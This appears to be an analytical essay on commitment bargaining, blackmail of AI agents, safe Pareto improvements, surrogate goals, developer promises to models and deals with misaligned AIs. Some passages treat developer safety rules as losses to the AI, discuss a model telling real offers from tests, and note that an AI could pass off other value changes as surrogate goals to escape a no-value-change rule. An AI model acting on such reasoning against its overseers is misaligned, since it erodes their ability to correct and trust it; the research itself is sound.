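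Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

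Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it ends. The post also gives a reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in an October stock market filing, where false statements carry legal risk. The 14-day rule has weaker backing. It exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

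Outside evaluators could make such promises firmer. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to employees', and METR's review shows that outsiders will publicly disagree with the company. But an evaluator can only report a broken promise, not enforce it. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval. It doesn't have to give advance notice, but it must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

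Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement. He rejects a full stop because he thinks AI can be built safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Putting these rules into law would probably make them last longer, since no company could then revise them on its own.

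Frequent revision has one advantage for limiting an AI's exposure, because a developer rewriting its policy will normally look at its current model. Anthropic has made two major rewrites in a little over three years, or about 0.6 a year. If every major rewrite ended any demand that depended on the old model's willingness to yield, a demand of $1 million a year would cost about $1.6 million in total.

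### Promises made to models

Developers have also begun making promises to the models. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would keep the weights of every publicly released Claude model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models about their preferences before retiring them, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is easy to believe because storage costs little and gives rivals no advantage, so the company would gain almost nothing by breaking it. The promise could still fail if Anthropic went bankrupt. It also has a drawback for a repaired agent, because a blackmailer would need a preserved copy to predict the agent from its original weights. So the promise benefits such an agent only if the company keeps the copies secure.

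Another protection is Anthropic's 2026 usage policy, which forbids users to treat its models with sustained and needless cruelty. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the rule is enforced mainly through Claude's existing ability to end abusive conversations. The rule applies to users and is not a promise to Claude, but Claude can use this ability without waiting for Anthropic to act.

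Some safety researchers want to go further and make deals with AI systems. A model whose aims differ from its developer's could reveal this and receive something it wants in return, such as money spent on a cause it cares about. A model that follows CDT would have reason to accept, because revealing its aims would cause it to be paid. But any model would find the offer hard to trust, because it can't sue, may no longer be running when payment is due, and can't easily tell a real offer from a test.

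Suppose revealing its aims would cost the model the equivalent of $2 million, and the developer offers $10 million. The model should accept only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. If nine in ten such offers are tests that never pay, it should refuse. Using fake offers in tests therefore makes a developer's real offers less believable.

Promises are also less likely to survive the longer they take to come due. If promises to models lapsed at a rate of 41% a year, like the pause pledge, one due in five years would have a 13% chance of surviving, compared with 95% at a rate of 1% a year. The developer could improve the odds by giving the money in advance to an independent trustee with a legal duty to spend it as agreed. It could also keep its smaller promises publicly, so that later models learn of them.

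Paying first would remove the model's doubts, but the developer would have to trust the model to do its part afterward. A repaired agent can lose here if the developer decides by studying the agent's original code, because the developer will predict that the agent takes the money and does nothing, and so will make no offer. Suppose being reliable would raise the chance of the $10 million by 90 percentage points and doing its part would still cost the agent $2 million. By the formula for missed rewards, the agent forgoes $7 million. An FDT agent would do its part, so it would receive the offer.

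### Whose loss is it?

The calculations so far cover what the AI loses, but not whether anyone should mind. If an AI shares human aims, people lose when it does. For example, when a criminal extorts $100 million from an AI that runs a hospital charity, patients go without treatment. A needless restriction on such an AI also deprives people of whatever good it would have done.

If an AI's aims differ from people's, a restriction from its developer may be what keeps people safe. Suppose a rule costs people $1 million a year in lost benefits if the AI shares their aims, and prevents $50 million a year in harm if it doesn't. The rule is worth having if the chance that the AI's aims differ is above about 2%. Nobody can currently rule out a 2% chance for a very capable system, so it may be good that its developer's policies cause it a large loss.

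Losses to outsiders are different, because if an AI with bad aims pays a blackmailer, the money goes from one dangerous party to another, and the blackmailer has more to spend on the next virus. An estimate of the exposure should therefore count losses to a developer's safety rules separately from losses to criminals or rivals.

In theory, an AI built to refuse blackmail would not also refuse its developer's safety rules, because the developer would restrict a dangerous model whether or not it expected the model to agree. An FDT agent that understood this would comply, just as a CDT agent would. But FDT is unfinished, so a developer can't be sure that its model would reason this way. It is safer for the developer to enforce the rules itself, for example by controlling what the model can access, so that the protection doesn't depend on the model's decision theory.

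## Does renegotiation remove the loss or only the waste?

A commitment can also end because the parties agree to change it. They have a reason to do so once a threat has failed. If the AI refuses to pay the researcher who is blackmailing it, both would be better off if the researcher called off the virus, even without being paid.

As with the company's smart contract, a threat fails if its maker can freely cancel it. The researcher had no way to cancel the original virus. With a way to cancel, the threat would work only if backing down cost them more than the $150 million they would lose in the crash.

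### The price of backing down

*Commitment Tactics* (2009) quotes an example from Schelling in which a union will insist on $2 in wage talks and expects management to offer $1.60. Union officials stir up the members before the talks, so an official who later settles for $1.60 has to face them.

The economist Vincent Crawford modeled tactics of this kind in 1982. Two bargainers announce demands, and if the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to back down. Neither knows at the start what backing down will cost, and each later learns only their own cost. If both find the cost too high, the talks fail. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996) studies bargainers who can revoke their demands at a cost. The more each further concession costs a bargainer, the larger that bargainer's share.

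Chlass and Miettinen note that when both sides know these costs, such models predict an efficient outcome, and commitment typically affects only who gets what. To see how this could work with the blackmail figures, suppose the AI refuses, and the two sides then talk and split the gain from avoiding the crash evenly. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Researcher's cost of backing down | Least the researcher would accept | Most the AI would pay | Payment after an even split |
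|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 150 | 80 |
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 280 | 130 | 150 | 140 |
| over 300 | over 150 | 150 | no deal |

An AI that expects such talks should refuse the first demand whenever backing down would cost the researcher less than $200 million, because it will then pay less than $100 million. Even a repaired agent can reason this way about an old commitment, since its refusal causes the talks. Renegotiation can therefore reduce the payment itself, but if backing down would cost the researcher more than $200 million, the AI does better to pay the original $100 million.

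An efficient outcome can also be very unequal. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) constructs an equilibrium of a repeated game in which a very patient player who starts with more than half of the total can expect to get nearly all of it. Renegotiation would barely change that result, because almost no further change would benefit both players.

### Less damage, same payment

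Suppose an AI gives in to 80% of blackmail threats, paying $100 million each time, and refuses the other 20% to discourage future blackmailers, suffering $150 million in damage each time. Its expected loss per threat is $80 million in payments plus $30 million in damage, or $110 million. Now suppose the researcher replaces the virus with a threat to burn $150 million of their own money, which would cost the AI only $10 million, and the AI gives in exactly as often as before.

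| | AI's expected payments | AI's expected damage | AI's total cost | Researcher's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | 80 | 30 | 110 | 50 |
| Milder threat, AI gives in 80% of the time | 80 | 2 | 82 | 50 |
| Milder threat, AI always refuses | 0 | 10 | 10 | −150 |

In the middle row, the AI saves $28 million and the researcher loses nothing. Game theorists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would have bargained without it. That matters because they may disagree about how the bargaining would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each player in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will think a coin toss to decide who swerves is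 a good deal.

The saving comes entirely from the threats the AI refuses. A repaired agent that always gives in to old commitments suffers no conflict damage, so a milder threat saves it nothing and it still pays $100 million each time. An FDT agent may save something. When 90% of threats are predictive, its $15 million average loss comes entirely from blind commitments. If the parties behind those commitments accepted the milder threat, its loss would fall to $1 million. The repaired agent's excess loss would then rise from $85 million to $99 million, because the FDT agent would be losing less.

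Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results fit this. Their most widely applicable method fails only when every outcome the players might reach has the same total value and no other outcome has a higher total. In that case the players are only dividing a fixed sum, and there is no waste to remove.

### Why the AI has to keep giving in

It is a strong assumption that the AI's rate of concession stays fixed. Once refusing costs $10 million and paying costs $100 million, an AI that only compares the two costs will always refuse. The researcher would foresee this and keep the virus.

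One solution is to make bad outcomes less severe while shrinking all the gaps between outcomes by the same proportion, so each side has the same reasons for each choice as before. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a payoff of *v* in the original dispute becomes 0.6*v* + 2 in the replacement. A loss of 5 would become a loss of 1, while a gain of 5 would stay the same. With the blackmail figures, if paying still costs $100 million, refusing must cost more than that, so the AI's total cost can't fall below $100 million, compared with $110 million originally.

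Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe another solution, which uses an outside investor. The parties agree that if they clash, nobody will carry out the harm, but each will pay the investor as much as the harm would have cost them. The investor buys this right in advance. In the blackmail case, a clash would bring in $300 million and happens 20% of the time, so the right is worth $60 million. If the parties share that equally, the AI's expected cost falls to $80 million. This removes the damage but leaves the blackmail payments unchanged. The AI has no new reason to refuse, because refusing still costs it $150 million. The scheme works only if the investor can't influence what the parties do.

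A surrogate goal changes what an AI cares about. The AI's owner gives it an extra aim that matters to nobody else, such as preventing other people from burning their own money, and the AI treats a threat against that aim as seriously as an ordinary threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can do this. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn the money the rumors would have cost.

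Instructing a model to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat worked poorly. Retraining worked much better, and so did a three-step routine in which the model detected a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows nobody will be hurt may be less inclined to give in. These results are for older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and cover only the target's side. Whoever makes the threat would also have to believe that the AI really cares about burned money.

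Even if the AI gives in as often as before, the number of threats may rise. If a failed threat cost the blackmailer only $10 million instead of $150 million, he would need only about a 9% chance of being paid to break even, down from 60%. The AI's saving would disappear if it received 34% more threats, or if the demand rose from $100 million to $135 million. The surrogate threats in the experiment avoid part of this problem because they cost the person making them as much as the originals.

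The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this danger to moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks. It expects a party to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. The Center is still working out how a party could check this. The party might ask whether the other side's demands depend on whether it joins, or even on whether it is expected to join.

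### Programs that keep their demands

Two AIs that can read each other's code could write the improvement into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes renegotiation programs, which start with the demands their owners would have made anyway. If the demands clash and both programs accept the same better outcome, they take it. Otherwise they carry out their original plans.

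In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 gives the first assistant's owner a payoff of 3 and the other owner 1, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each owner 1. If each assistant insists on its owner's favorite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Renegotiation programs would make the same demands but fall back on slot 3. Similarly, two countries about to fight over territory could hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance equal to its chance of winning the war. This would preserve the stronger country's advantage without a war.

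The parties still have to agree on which better outcome to take. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and the result is chosen from the overlap. Under their assumptions, players are willing to accept enough outcomes that each gets at least as much as in its own worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each player 1. In the blackmail case, paying the full $100 million is efficient, so the AI would be guaranteed only to lose no more than that, which is no better than a repaired agent already does by giving in.

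The guarantee also depends on each player being certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They might, judging by the scheduling example. An owner who gives way gets 1, while one who insists now gets at least 1 and perhaps 3, so insisting can no longer leave an owner worse off than giving way. If both insist, they share 2 instead of the 4 they could have had. The Center acknowledges the other side may have little to lose by bargaining harder against this kind of program. It thinks attaching conditions to the fallback offer could solve this, but hasn't confirmed it.

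Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Letting players pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, especially when combined with the proportional method. It also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because players could then also argue about how to divide the gain.

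### How quickly can parties reopen a commitment?

Reopening a commitment takes longer when more parties have to agree. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, notes that any one party to a collective deal can hold out for better terms. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of agreeing to a change in any year, independently of the others. Two parties would both agree in 81% of years, but 27 parties would all agree in only about 6%, so they would need about 17 years on average. If an AI refused a demand and suffered $1.5 million a year in harm until all the parties agreed, the delay would cost it about $26 million with 27 parties and $1.9 million with two. A rule that lets a majority amend the commitment would shorten the wait.

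The parties who want to reopen a commitment may also be unable to change it. An AI developer can revise its own policy, but the company that locked its deposit in a smart contract can't. In other cases nobody is left to bargain with, because the company that published a contract no longer exists or the officers in a bunker have lost contact with their government. The AI then can't reduce even the waste, whichever decision theory it follows.

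Delaying when commitments bind would give parties time to notice a clash. A blockchain or an international body could make every commitment tentative for a day, so the two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60% would see the conflict before their demands became binding. The rules would have to prevent either side from ending its own waiting period early, or the parties would race to do that instead. The rules could also let only the party whose commitment binds later make its final decision depend on the other's. In Chicken, the driver who committed first would then go straight and the other would swerve, which would avoid the crash but still let the first driver win. The system would also fail if parties could bind themselves elsewhere, and it would not affect commitments that were already binding when it began.

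The Center thinks surrogate goals, too, may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. It also warns that a sensible safety rule, forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, could stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis that killed or cut off the humans. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone. The exception would need careful limits, since an AI might claim that some other change to its values was a surrogate goal.

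### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Advanced AI could speed up this kind of bargaining by comparing many more proposals than human negotiators can and by acting as an arbiter that both sides trust. The Center expects highly capable AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, unless the AIs or the people in charge have mistakenly ruled these improvements out. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

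Forethought argues that some deals should be made before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI might rapidly improve itself and transform the economy. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both countries value each tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to get 5,000 each.

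The benefit shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. Forethought measures it by what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to be willing to give up the gamble:

| One side's chance of winning | Units left over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 99% | 879 |

Forethought shows that the expected benefit falls with time whatever the starting odds, provided both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally. The leader may want to wait, but the side that is behind has more reason to hurry and can offer the leader a larger share to settle now.

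After one side has won, the same deal becomes very hard to renegotiate. The winner gives up about 5,000 units by keeping it, and every unit the winner takes back comes from the loser, so no change in the division would suit both. The deal lasts only if the winner can't break it. Forethought suggests that each country could put AI systems in charge of retaliating against violations, much like Dead Hand but with proportionate responses. The two countries could also build a joint force run by AI. Such enforcement would increase the losses from backing down, and it would protect unwise deals as well as good ones.

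An AI built later to serve the winner would face an old commitment that takes half of what its side could otherwise control. If the two countries made the deal because they feared each other, the commitment is blind toward the AI, and even an FDT agent would comply. The total loss could therefore be enormous and permanent while the excess loss is close to zero.

Advanced AI seems more likely to reduce the damage from conflict than to reduce the payments. Two AIs that can both amend their commitments may settle a clash in minutes, but a party already receiving its payments gains nothing by renegotiating. If AI also provides firmer ways to commit, that party can increase its own penalty for backing down, which in Muthoo's model gives it a larger share.

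Forethought discusses several ways to keep early deals from becoming traps. One is to negotiate in stages. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. A review helps less if one side has become much stronger by then and can insist on better terms, and both sides may race to be stronger when the date arrives. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model judged that it had been unwise given what they knew when they made it. A simpler protection is to limit how much anyone can sign away. If the limit were 10% of a party's future resources, even a deal that nobody could reopen would leave that party, and any AI working for it, with the other 90%.
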